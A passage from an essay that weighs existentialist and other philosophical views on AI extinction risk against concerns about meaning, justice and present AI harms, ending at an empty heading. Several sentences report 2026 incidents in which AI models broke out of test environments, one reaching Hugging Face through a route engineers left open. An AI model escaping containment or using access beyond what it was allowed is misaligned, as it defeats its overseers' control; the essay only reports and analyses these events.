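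He feared, in a passage that Hecker quotes, that calculation might come to be "the only way of thinking". This fear leaves room for calculation as one way among several. Schuster and Woods similarly accept it as a tool for assessing existential risks but criticise heavy reliance on statistical models. Read this way, the objection is to the rule that people should always do whatever has the most expected value, not to estimating a danger before deciding what to do about it.

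### Sacrificing the living to the future

When de Beauvoir (1947), in *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, wrote about the future, the German occupation of France had ended only three years earlier, and many people around her excused the violence of Stalin's government by pointing to the society it would create. She describes their reasoning in terms that a longtermist would recognise: however many people a movement sacrifices today, infinitely more will benefit later. Her case against it has this structure:

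1. Individual people are the source of all value. "Mankind" is not a further being to which anyone could sacrifice them.
2. People can aim only at a future that their present projects actually reach. What lies beyond is unknown, and cannot justify anything they do.
3. So nobody may treat living people as mere means to a distant future.

She supports the second premise by saying that the time beyond our reach could as easily be chaos or death as paradise. The Earth may one day freeze, and today's victories would then count for as little as today's crimes. Camus, who rejected the name "existentialist", argues similarly in *The Rebel* (1951), where he writes that "Real generosity toward the future lies in giving all to the present." He says only an observer outside history could see the whole of it, so nobody can act on a plan for all of history. He also says every political undertaking is a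 risk, and he denies that a risk can justify unlimited harm.

De Beauvoir considers weighing the chances of success, multiplied by the stake, against the immediate sacrifice, which is very like an expected value calculation. She calls the idea "utopian". She thinks one person's suffering cannot be measured on the same scale as what millions of others might gain.

De Beauvoir takes an example from a novel by John Dos Passos. After a strike, a court has condemned some American miners to death. Their comrades can appeal through official channels, with an excellent chance of saving them, or the Communist Party can run a sensational international campaign that will win it publicity and get the miners killed. De Beauvoir would save the miners. She refuses to exchange three actual people for a weak and very uncertain chance of doing slightly more for future humanity. An expected value calculation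 could easily favor the campaign. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, sacrificing three miners would be justified by that calculation if it raised the probability of that future by more than three in ten thousand trillion. Bostrom doesn't recommend such trades, and he allows for moral ends other than impersonal concern for humanity, but his reason for not recommending them has to come from outside the calculation.

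De Beauvoir is much less hostile to numbers than this example suggests. She recalls a follower of Kant who insisted that choosing one person's death was as immoral as letting ten thousand die. She agrees that each death is a total loss to the person who dies, and that there are never ten thousand copies of one death. But someone who has to decide can also count the people involved, and she thinks it is then logical, though outrageous, to save the greater number. She thinks it reasonable to kill a suspected traitor who may be innocent if sparing him would put ten innocent people at risk. She also thinks some Resistance attacks could be legitimate even though the Germans burned whole villages in return.

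So she never quite asserts the flat ban in the conclusion above. She asks people not to decide hastily, and to inflict less evil than they prevent. Meeting the second request already requires comparing amounts, however roughly. Camus, too, writes that even the greatest effort can only reduce the world's suffering "arithmetically", and he still wants people to make that effort.

De Beauvoir does not treat distance in time as decisive either. She accepts that members of a campaign against colonial rule can aim concretely, through the movement and the institutions they build, at something they will not live to see. Some projects, she says, have a hold on one or two centuries. That is long enough for most work on AI safety, and far longer than the ten years Hubinger's warning covers. A catastrophe before 2036 would kill people who are alive now, so wanting to prevent it does not require appealing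 to a mythical future. Her objection applies much more strongly to calculations that span a billion years.

A defender can also ask who is being used as a mere means. Most of de Beauvoir's examples involve killing, imprisoning or deceiving people. A donor who pays for safety research instead of malaria nets does none of these, although some children may die without the nets. De Beauvoir briefly discusses a similar case, in which a social worker with limited money and time hesitates over whom to help and seems hateful to the people she deals with. De Beauvoir thinks help has a firmer basis where a real bond connects the giver with the recipient, provided that loyalty to some people stays open to everyone else. This gives some precedence to people who already depend on us, but it is unclear how much, and those same people could be among the victims of an AI catastrophe.

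De Beauvoir also tells of a sick young woman who wept because she had to leave her home and her work. Someone told her that only getting well mattered, and she replied that if nothing mattered, she had no reason to get well. De Beauvoir thinks she was right. The same reply applies to anyone who tells people that all their other concerns can wait until humanity is safe from AI, although it gave the young woman no reason to refuse treatment.

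The argument is stronger against some ways of reducing the risk. Schuster and Woods report that Bostrom and others have suggested pervasive surveillance, perhaps combined with a benevolent authoritarianism, as the most likely way to stop people bent on destroying the world. De Beauvoir held that a democracy that defends itself by oppression gives up the values it meant to defend. Surveillance of everyone would certainly take freedom from people alive now, and nobody can guarantee the safety it is meant to provide.

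The objection applies even more strongly to the companies. If developers believe that superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and carry on because of the future it might bring, they are risking billions of lives for their own project. De Beauvoir notes that even people who want a victory and know it requires sacrifice will ask, "why with my blood rather than with another's?" Bostrom has a partial reply, since in his model the people who run the risk are also those who stand to gain the long lives. But the gamble is not equally good for all of them, because a healthy 20-year-old has far more to lose than someone of 80, and nobody has asked either of them whether they accept the risk.

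### "It's happening anyway"

One way of using the excuse that Coxon put to his former colleagues is an example of what Jean-Paul Sartre, in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), calls *bad faith*, a kind of self-deception in which people hide their own freedom from themselves. Sartre's best-known example is a café waiter whose movements are a little too precise. He is trying to be a waiter in the way that an inkwell is an inkwell, as though he had no alternative. In fact he chooses to get up at five, and could stay in bed tomorrow and lose his job.

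Sartre was not writing about AI, but his idea of bad faith can be extended fairly naturally to the people who build it. Whether anyone builds superintelligence, how fast and under what conditions depends on decisions by researchers, executives, investors and governments. Someone who calls the outcome inevitable while helping to bring it about is treating those decisions, including their own, as if they were outside anyone's control. Calling the outcome inevitable does not remove that person's responsibility, because going along with others is also a choice.

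De Beauvoir makes the same complaint about political leaders. If history can take only one path, nobody has to feel the anguish of choosing, and nobody has grounds for regret or revolt. She thinks leaders understand this, and calls the doctrine of historical necessity "much more a weapon than a faith". She says they preach it because they know that soldiers could disobey.

Heidegger also denies that technology is "a fate that compels", and rejects both pushing on with it blindly and rebelling against it helplessly. But he was gloomier elsewhere, and Hecker quotes him as saying that no group of statesmen, scientists or business leaders could slow or direct history in the atomic age. A critic who wants to combine Heidegger's attack on calculation with an appeal to responsibility has to reject that remark.

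Existential risk researchers also make a milder claim of inevitability. As Hecker describes the field, they reason that natural disasters will sooner or later destroy a humanity that stops developing, so more technology is the only way to survive in the long run. The future of humanity then becomes hard to tell apart from the future of technology. Schuster and Woods reply that people never have to bind themselves to a superior intelligence. The researchers may well be right that survival over millions of years requires technology, but that doesn't show that anyone has to build superintelligence in the next ten years.

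The best reply to the charge of bad faith is that the competition is real. An employer can replace a researcher who resigns, and a company that stops may fall behind its rivals. Sartre allows for this, because he thinks people also deceive themselves when they pretend their circumstances don't limit them. "It's happening anyway" may be an accurate forecast for one employee, but it makes much less sense coming from all the companies and governments together, because their decisions are making it happen.

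Even the employee can't decide what to do from the forecast alone. Coxon resigned, while Hubinger stayed to work on alignment, and either choice could be an honest response to the same facts. Existentialists demand that each of them treat the decision as their own.

This argument supports action on the risk. Hubinger's 10% is partly an estimate of what his own colleagues and competitors will do, and they could act differently, whereas an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth doesn't depend on what astronomers want. For the same reason, a high estimate doesn't prove that the case is hopeless. But the argument supports action on present harms just as well, because a company also makes a choice when it releases a system that it knows criminals will use for fraud. The argument therefore doesn't show whether the risk or present harms deserve more attention.

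Calculation can also be a way to avoid a decision. De Beauvoir remembers reading Hegel in the Bibliothèque nationale in August 1940, two months after the German army entered Paris, and feeling a great calm. Hegel's system placed everything that happened within one rational history. Once she was back in the street, the system was no longer any use to her. A person who says that a calculation leaves only one acceptable policy may be looking for the same calm.

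Careful users of expected value, including Bostrom, don't claim that calculation settles the question. In his own work, the best delay before launching superintelligence may be a matter of months if only people alive today count, and vastly longer if future people count as well. Someone has to choose whom to count before calculating, and calculation can't settle that choice. De Beauvoir thought that all political decisions were like this. She says people have to estimate the chances as well as they can, but must decide "without help" whether to accept the risk.

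## Which comes first, a meaningful life or human survival?

De Beauvoir left people to decide which risks to accept, but other philosophers have ranked the dangers. Some hold that losing what makes a human life worth living is a much nearer danger than being killed by machines, or even a greater one. Others start from the same concern for meaning but conclude that survival must come first, because little else would matter if humanity were about to end.

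### Heidegger on the hydrogen bomb

On 30 October 1955 Heidegger gave a memorial address for the composer Conradin Kreutzer in his own home town, Messkirch, and spent most of it warning about the atomic age. The American chemist Wendell Stanley had told a meeting of Nobel laureates that summer that chemists would soon be able to make and alter living matter at will. Heidegger said that an attack on human nature was being prepared through technology, and that the explosion of a hydrogen bomb "means little" compared with it. He granted that a third world war might annihilate humanity, but said that a far greater danger would threaten precisely when the danger of war had passed.

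He was afraid that people would stop reflecting. Calculative thinking takes certain conditions as given and works out how to get results from them, with or without numbers. Meditative thinking asks what the whole undertaking means. He says that people need both, but that technology might dazzle them so much that they practise only calculation. They would then have thrown away what makes them human, since he regards human beings as essentially meditative beings.

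Even if all of this is true, it doesn't make the loss of reflection worse than annihilation. A nuclear war that killed everyone would end reflection too, along with everything else. Losing reflection alone could be worse only if a life without it were worse than no life at all, and Heidegger gives no argument for that. Someone who never asks what technology means may still love her children. He also compares thoughtlessness to a fallow field, and a field can lie fallow only if something could grow there. By that comparison, people could take up reflection again after a thoughtless century, but not after extinction.

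A more charitable reading is that Heidegger expected humanity to survive and was asking what kind of life would follow. He did predict that people would tame atomic energy. On this reading, he was warning that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, and an AI safety researcher could agree. His practical advice was to use technical devices while remaining free to put them down. That may help someone who spends too long talking to a chatbot, but it doesn't protect anyone from a pathogen that a stranger designed with one.

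### Alive but diminished

The philosopher Nir Eisikovits ranks the dangers of AI in a similar way. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed a statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, Eisikovits (2023) replied that Covid-19 had killed almost seven million people and the atomic bombs dropped on Japan probably more than 200,000, while AI was nowhere near capable of such damage. He considered AI an existential danger only in the philosophical sense.

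Eisikovits argues that people who let algorithms decide whom to hire or who gets a loan make fewer judgements and so become worse at judging. Recommendation systems replace lucky discoveries of places and people with predictions of what someone will like. And if chatbots make the university essay pointless, teachers lose an important way of teaching critical thinking. He expects humanity to survive these losses but to be poorer for them.

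Eisikovits's ranking depended on what AI could do in 2023. He called the disaster scenarios science fiction because AI systems could not plan a chain of goals and had no independent access to enough infrastructure. He can no longer rule the scenarios out on those grounds after the break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026, though these don't show that AI could kill everyone. But his point about judgement has probably become more pressing, because people have less reason to practise a skill once a machine is better at it.

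Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman". At a 2023 conference, she questioned Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI. She asked how a system without empathy, conscious self-reflection or moral intelligence could be more than human merely because it solves problems faster. She thinks the label hides what people value about being human and encourages them to think less of their own agency.

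Bengio could give the same warning without the word. A system can attack a power grid without having an inner life, and Vallor agrees with him that putting powerful, unreliable AI into infrastructure and defence is dangerous. Her argument doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, but it does affect what would count as one. Greaves had in mind successors to humanity that were sentient as well as intelligent. People who see themselves mainly as problem-solvers may overlook sentience and accept efficient machines as successors. If those machines were "dark inside", as Vallor describes today's AI, nobody would be left to enjoy the future.

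Waelen (2026), in *Existentialists wanted*, makes the more modest complaint that philosophers of AI write recommendations for governments and developers, but few of them advise ordinary users on how to live. AI is changing how people relate to their loved ones, their colleagues and their own abilities, and she calls for an existentialist philosophy of AI to help them make sense of this. One can agree that the subject is neglected and still think extinction would be far worse. A philosopher with something useful to say about identity may also have nothing to contribute to controlling a superintelligence.

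### How much does losing one's work take away?

Work is a good test of how serious a loss of meaning can be, because AI might take jobs from many people at once. A common reassurance is that these people can find meaning elsewhere. The philosopher John Danaher argues that they might do better, since hobbies and voluntary work also offer achievement and community, without the hierarchy and limited freedom of most jobs. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, replies that people can't exchange one source of meaning for another so easily.

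Part of his reason is that where a job is a mark of respectability, people who lose theirs may come to see themselves as failures, however they spend their days. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who studied "deaths of despair" in the United States and concluded that the destruction of working-class jobs had led to despair mainly through the loss of dignity, marriage and community, and less through the loss of money.

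The other part concerns the individual. On the theories that Scripter favours, activities give a life meaning because a person has built commitments and an identity around them over many years. Suppose self-driving lorries suddenly replaced lorry drivers. A driver who sees life on the road as part of who he is may have neither the training nor the wish to become a musician, even if music would be a richer source of meaning for somebody else. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack", and the disappearance of a whole kind of source a "meaning wipe". AI could cause both at once, leaving people with little time to adjust and no similar source to move to. A universal basic income would replace the driver's wages but not the meaning he found in his work.

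The harm can be severe, and estimates that count only lives saved, like Gowers's, leave most of it out. But Scripter's argument covers only a transitional period, when many people still have jobs and others have lost theirs. He accepts that people can form new identities, though some never manage it, and that later generations who have never worked may have nothing to grieve for. So the loss he describes could end with the people who suffer it. Extinction would also take away whatever the driver's grandchildren might have cared about instead. Scripter sets aside a longer-term possibility, which Danaher and Bostrom have both explored, that AI might take over so much that other activities lose their point as well. That loss might be permanent and would be much harder to compare with extinction.

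### Sartre, Jaspers and Anders on the bomb

In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Sartre published an essay on the end of the war in the first issue of his journal *Les Temps modernes*. He wrote that if humanity went on living, it would be because it had decided to, not simply because it had been born, and that it would have to renew this decision every day. Sartre had always held that individuals are responsible for their own lives, and here he extended this idea to the species. On this view, working to prevent extinction is compatible with the existentialist's concerns, because choosing to continue is part of taking responsibility for one's existence.

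Karl Jaspers did not give survival absolute priority. In *The Future of Mankind* (1958) he warned that the atomic bomb could end human life and that totalitarian rule could leave no life worth living. He had lived through the Nazi years in Germany with his Jewish wife, and he refused to rule out risking nuclear war to prevent such a regime from taking over the world. Tyrannies can fall, whereas extinction is permanent, but this difference would disappear if a regime could use technology to keep itself in power forever. On Bostrom's broad definition, Jaspers was in effect comparing two existential risks.

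Günther Anders wanted to know why people who understood what the atomic bomb could do were so little troubled by it. *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (Bellafiore, 2026) recounts his years of correspondence with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had flown in support of the attack on Hiroshima. Eatherly regarded the flight as just another job at the time, but later felt such anguish that he repeatedly tried to kill himself. Anders blamed what he called the "Promethean gap" between what people can do with technology and what they can imagine. He thought people could grasp the horror of killing one person, but that when faced with a hundred thousand deaths, their minds freeze and they retreat into cold calculation.

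This complaint about calculation differs from Heidegger's, and it gives as much reason to calculate as to distrust calculation. If our imagination fails well below a hundred thousand deaths, we need arithmetic to distinguish a hundred thousand from eight billion. Parfit meant his comparison of the two nuclear wars to correct this kind of mistaken intuition.

Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, applies the Promethean gap to how people received Coxon's warning. A *New York Times* editorial had argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, as the world did with nuclear weapons. Mudd thinks the difficult part is reaching that decision. People can picture the mushroom clouds of nuclear war and the morgues of a pandemic, but they hear about a loss of control over AI as probabilities and alignment failures. The benefits of AI, from cured diseases to life on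 other planets, are much easier to picture. She sees a clash between two ways of imagining the end. In one, catastrophe is a possible passage to something greater, and whoever hesitates is responsible for suffering that technology could have prevented.

Mudd is explaining how people can give a danger too little attention, which is a separate issue from whether meaning or survival matters more. If she is right, public indifference to AI risk is poor evidence that the risk is small, but it is no evidence that the risk is large, since imaginary dangers are also hard to picture accurately. Filmmakers have supplied plenty of vivid images of murderous machines, so the public may lack realistic images more than vivid ones.

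### Jonas's rule against staking humanity

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas developed his duty to keep humanity in existence into a rule about gambling. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All action involves some element of gambling, and people often gamble with things that belong to others.
2. They may sometimes stake part of what others have, because otherwise nobody could act at all.
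3. They may never stake everything others have merely to gain something better. A statesman may risk his nation's existence to save it from destruction or slavery, but not to make it more splendid.
4. A technology that might end or disfigure humanity puts at stake everything that everyone has. It also affects future people, whose consent nobody can obtain or assume.
5. So nobody may take that gamble for the sake of progress.

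Jonas applies the rule to humanity's essence as well as its existence. He would therefore forbid a technology that left people alive but no longer capable of responsibility, which is close to what Heidegger feared. Because the rule covers both, Jonas doesn't have to say which loss would be worse.

Jonas thinks that when humanity itself is at stake, people should treat a serious possibility of disaster as though it were certain, and give warnings of doom more weight than promises of bliss. He reasons that we can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. His rule doesn't depend on large numbers, and would be the same for ten thousand future people as for Bostrom's 10¹⁶, and for a 1% risk as for a 10% one. People following it would reject the gamble for 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model of superintelligence, even where the expected gain in years is enormous.

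The exception for averting disaster, however, makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose someone wants to build superintelligence because it could prevent an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Either choice then puts humanity at risk, and the rule can't settle the matter until somebody estimates which danger is greater. Applying it also requires a way to tell serious possibilities from far-fetched ones, since almost any new technology could conceivably end in disaster. Jonas therefore needs some judgement of how likely these outcomes are, though not a precise probability. His argument is most effective against developers who would accept a substantial risk of extinction for the sake of cures and abundance.

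### Scheffler's doomsday and infertility cases

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler reaches a similar concern for survival without asserting a duty. In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife*, he uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks his listeners to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

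Most people would be dismayed to learn that the world would end, even if they wouldn't be there to see it, partly because someone who values a thing normally wants it to last. They must therefore care about more than their own experiences. Few would calculate whether the end of the world was good on balance, although it would stop torture and misery as well as love and friendship. Scheffler infers that people don't care only about bringing about the best consequences.

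They would also lose interest in much of what they were doing. A cancer researcher knows that a cure may be decades away and that its value lies in the many people it would save over a long time. Without those people, she would have little reason to continue her research. The same applies to reforming institutions, protecting the environment and probably having children. Yet researchers willingly work on cures they don't expect to live to see, so the prospect of their own deaths doesn't have this effect. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, other people's survival matters more to them than their own.

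One objection is that this shows only that nobody pursues an unreachable goal. Scheffler agrees that nobody does, but thinks the objection overlooks how surprising it is that people willingly pursue goals that only others will live to see reached. Another objection is that nothing would matter to us without oxygen either, and we don't conclude that oxygen matters more than our lives. Scheffler answers that a lack of oxygen would stop us valuing things only by killing us, whereas we would see the coming end of humanity as a *reason* to value them less.

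The asteroid kills everyone's friends and children, and grief for them might account for most of the dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will disappear with the last generation. James portrays a world of apathy and suicide, where the narrator still seeks pleasure in books, music and wine but rarely finds it. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He calls this the "afterlife conjecture".

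Everyone alive today will die before very long, and governments do not treat this as a crisis. The infertile world differs from ours only in that nobody comes afterwards. If people would find that catastrophic, then unborn strangers matter more to them, in one respect, than their own survival. Their motive might be selfish, since the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it. Scheffler replies by imagining robots that provide all the care, and he does not believe people would then face the end calmly. He would presumably say the same of a future in which AI kept a last, childless generation in comfort.

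The conjecture is about what people would feel, and they could be mistaken. Scheffler imagines offering the inhabitants of the infertile world a drug that makes them believe, falsely, that humanity has a future. They would not expect the drug to make their work worth doing again. He takes this to show that people believe the value of their activities depends on there really being a future, but he admits that they might be wrong. He is confident that the value of cancer research does depend on it and less sure about scholarship. He makes exceptions for relief from severe pain, for friendship, and for games such as Monopoly, which never had any importance outside the game.

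### Would so much lose its point?

Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf, who commented on the lectures, both doubted that the damage would spread so far. Frankfurt objected that people value many things for their own sake. A string quartet that friends play together, for example, sounds no worse if nobody will play it in a hundred years. Scheffler allows that reactions to such activities might vary. But he suggests that we enjoy them as parts of a good life, and that our idea of a good life may assume that we belong to a chain of generations. He offers this as a possibility and illustrates it mainly with a novel, whereas everyday experience supports Frankfurt's objection.

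Wolf, in *The Significance of Doomsday* (2013), takes up a scene that Scheffler also discusses. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away. But Wolf asks why an earlier end to humanity should make homework pointless if its eventual end doesn't. Either Alvy is right, or people in the doomed world would be wrong to despair. Wolf leans towards the second view and thinks people could still find reason to care for and comfort one another.

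Scheffler's own account of Alvy is that people need humanity to last a long time, not forever, and cannot really fit billions of years into their thinking. That explains why people aren't upset, but Wolf was asking whether being upset would be justified. For some projects there is a better answer. A cure for cancer does an enormous amount of good if it spares people for ten thousand years before humanity ends, but very little if it arrives a month before the end. This answer doesn't help with poetry or friendship, so Wolf's question remains open for them. In *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, Gray (2017) goes further than either commentator and argues that the two scenarios might robustly preserve value and meaning.

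Even if the critics are right, much of Scheffler's argument stands. They can argue that music and friendship would still be worthwhile in a dying world without claiming the same of long-term medical research. People who filled their lives with other worthwhile things might also reasonably find it sad that nobody would come after them.

Scheffler concludes that people have reasons to protect future generations that differ from moral duties towards them, because people depend on those generations for much of what gives their own activities a point. He mentions climate change and nuclear proliferation as dangers people could act on. The argument doesn't require an estimate of how many people might ever live, because a future of ordinary length is enough to give a cancer researcher her reason to work. Someone can accept it even if they find the estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives absurd, or deny that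 failing to create people wrongs anyone.

Two of his qualifications bear on AI. He warns that belief in a personal afterlife may lead people to accept the end of life on Earth too easily. Someone who expects to live on as a mind uploaded to a computer could also accept it too easily. He also considers whether people would be consoled if a new species of non-human persons appeared just as humanity was disappearing. He thinks they might be, a little, but doubts that they would find this as good as the survival of their own kind. So on his view, even AI successors with rich inner lives would not fully replace what people depend on.

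Scheffler's cases are less useful for deciding how much to do about the risk, because he stipulates that everyone knows the end is coming. On an estimate like Hubinger's, humanity could still be more likely than not to survive the decade, and a cancer researcher would have good reason to carry on. Scheffler's argument implies that she has a personal stake in reducing the risk, but it doesn't settle whether she should leave the laboratory to work on AI safety.

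### Does a precondition deserve more attention?

People must be alive to lead meaningful lives, so survival is a precondition of meaning. If Scheffler is even partly right, it is also a precondition in a stronger sense, because people have reason to do many of the things they do only if they expect others to survive. That makes Heidegger's ranking harder to defend, since merely knowing that extinction was coming would take away much of what people reflect on and care about.

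But a precondition doesn't automatically deserve more attention than the things that depend on it. Nobody can live without oxygen, yet hardly anyone works on protecting the atmosphere's supply, because little threatens it. Parents can't read to their children at home if the house has burned down. Sensible parents fit a smoke alarm, test it occasionally and spend the evening reading. If they gave fire safety strict priority, they would never get to the reading, because they could always find something else to check.

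How much attention survival deserves therefore depends on how likely humanity is to die out and how much we can do about it. Parents who learned that their house had a one-in-ten chance of burning down within a decade would put the book aside for a while if they could do something to prevent it. If the chance were one in a million, they would be right to go on reading. We can't tell which of these situations humanity is in just from the fact that people must be alive to live meaningfully.

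When survival and meaning do conflict, survival has one advantage. Living people can sometimes recover a lost skill, a neglected habit of reflection or a sense of purpose, but extinction is permanent. This advantage disappears if the loss of meaning would also be permanent, as it might be under Jaspers's totalitarian regime or if AI took over everything people cared about doing. The argument therefore supports special caution about all irreversible losses, including those that leave everyone alive.

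Protecting meaningful lives and ensuring human survival often don't conflict. Scripter sympathises with proposals to slow the development and adoption of AI, because displaced workers would have more time to adapt. The delay could also give safety researchers more time to learn how to control the systems. The choice is harder with measures such as the pervasive surveillance that Bostrom and others have discussed. If it worked, such surveillance might save everyone's life, but it would take away some of the freedom for which Jaspers was prepared to risk a nuclear war.

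## Does concern about extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics make the *distraction claim*, which is that concern about existential risk usually draws attention or resources away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and lost work. Some measures might address both concerns, however. Slowing AI down, for example, might help both displaced workers and safety researchers.

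### What the critics say

Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* is a much-cited version of the argument that concern about extinction crowds out attention to present harms. The editorial appeared in June 2023, a month after the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk. The editorial argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the arguments for regulating them. It also argues that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, while other communities have little say.

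The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender listed the neglected harms in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. The harms include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Hanna and Bender accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that steers regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They also compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" with no ability to reason. That comparison is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI model's escape from a sealed test environment in the summer of 2026, but the harms they listed don't depend on whether models can reason.

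Critics repeated the claim in the autumn of 2026. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, had just won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms of AI. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that executives market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how unreliable those systems are. Philip Ball followed his September article with a longer one, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that politicians and journalists have let the industry set the terms of debate, and that critics should attack this framing more than the probabilities.

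Émile Torres, a philosopher who belonged to the existential-risk movement from 2009 to 2019, objects mainly to the people whose views get attention. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) traces the field of AI safety to thinkers who wanted to turn humanity into a posthuman species and feared that the technology they needed might kill everyone first. On this account, an "aligned" superintelligence was originally one that would deliver their utopia. In November, in *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) criticised journalists for giving members of this movement a platform while knowing little about its ideas. This history is relevant to Bostrom's hopes for a posthuman future but much less so to Gowers's estimate, and it doesn't show that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms.

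### Justice, attention and company interests

The distraction claim is about cause and effect, but its defenders often combine it with a moral claim that people harmed now should come first and a charge that the extinction story benefits AI companies. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

In a passage Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, says that AI systems already endanger low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter until then. Present victims have a strong claim because their injuries are certain, many of them were already badly off, and a particular company or agency is responsible and could stop. But extinction would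 kill the same people, and anyone whom a company exposes to a serious risk of death also has a complaint against it. Whittaker's argument is a reason not to postpone help, but few people who warn about extinction openly propose postponing it.

The moral claim is a reason to talk less about extinction only if such talk leaves present victims worse off. Otherwise, society can meet their claims and also prepare for a catastrophe. So a critic who thinks the attention is misplaced needs the causal claim as well as the moral one. Even if the talk does leave present victims worse off, it might still be justified, depending on how large the risk is and how much anyone can reduce it.

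Critics say concern about extinction could crowd out attention to present harms in two ways. First, misinformation and threats to privacy look trifling when people compare them with the end of humanity, according to BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024). Second, work on extinction could take funding from work on present harms. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) reply that people can attend to both kinds of risk. An opinion piece republished by Flux accepts that they can in theory, but adds that in practice "money and attention are finite".

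Critics give two opposite accounts of how the extinction story serves AI companies. Nature's editors thought it weakened the case for regulation, and Gebru says executives are lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* warned instead that the story would produce rules that suit the market leaders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that the US government license developers it trusted, and the head of Stability AI, a smaller rival, called such licences "a kinda moat". Gebru's term *regulatory capture*, meaning an industry's control of the rules intended to restrain it, could describe either outcome. Companies may well want weak rules or, failing that, rules that keep competitors out. But if critics count both lax and strict regulation as signs of capture, they need further evidence to tell capture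 from ordinary lawmaking.

In his September article, Ball says that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith, but he thinks such warnings shift responsibility from companies to machines. When the OpenAI model got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, many reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had been running it without the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left it a route to the internet. Saying that the model went rogue does make the company's carelessness harder to see. But Coxon blamed the companies, so people can warn about extinction without excusing them.

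Even if talk of extinction benefits AI companies, it need not reduce attention to present harms. A company could attract investors by making its technology sound dangerous while regulators pursued it for discrimination just as they would have anyway.

### The argument laid out

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning they find in the press:

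1. Public discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders direct their legislative proposals at AI that may exist in future.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
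3. So it distracts from that harm.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it both drew in investors and alarmed people. Executives are prominent in the debate, as in most industries, because they have money and power. Tobacco and energy executives used theirs to play down the dangers of their products.

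They find little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called the inaccurate and biased pictures from its image generator unacceptable, and the company took the tool offline. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted to publicise those risks. Politicians have also acted on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

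Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because more attention to one risk need not mean less for another. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, and funding for organisations working on it held steady or grew as concern about existential risk rose. They concede some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, helps with present harms but may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Overall, they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

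One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute would benefit if people stopped believing the distraction claim. Hanna's employer, the Distributed AI Research Institute, studies present harms and would benefit if people believed it. Both affiliations are reasons to check the arguments closely, though neither refutes them.

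The paper shows more convincingly that critics haven't proved their case than that they are wrong. Any one of the four effects could be enough to distract people, so a critic doesn't need all of them. The most direct route, through limited money and attention, isn't one of the four and comes up only in the discussion of the second premise. The paper's own evidence also has the weakness it finds in the critics' evidence. If ChatGPT could have caused investment and fear to rise together, it could also have caused the rise in funding for AI ethics, which might have been larger if fewer people had been worried about extinction. The political examples are from 2024 or earlier, before President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

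### What extinction headlines do to readers

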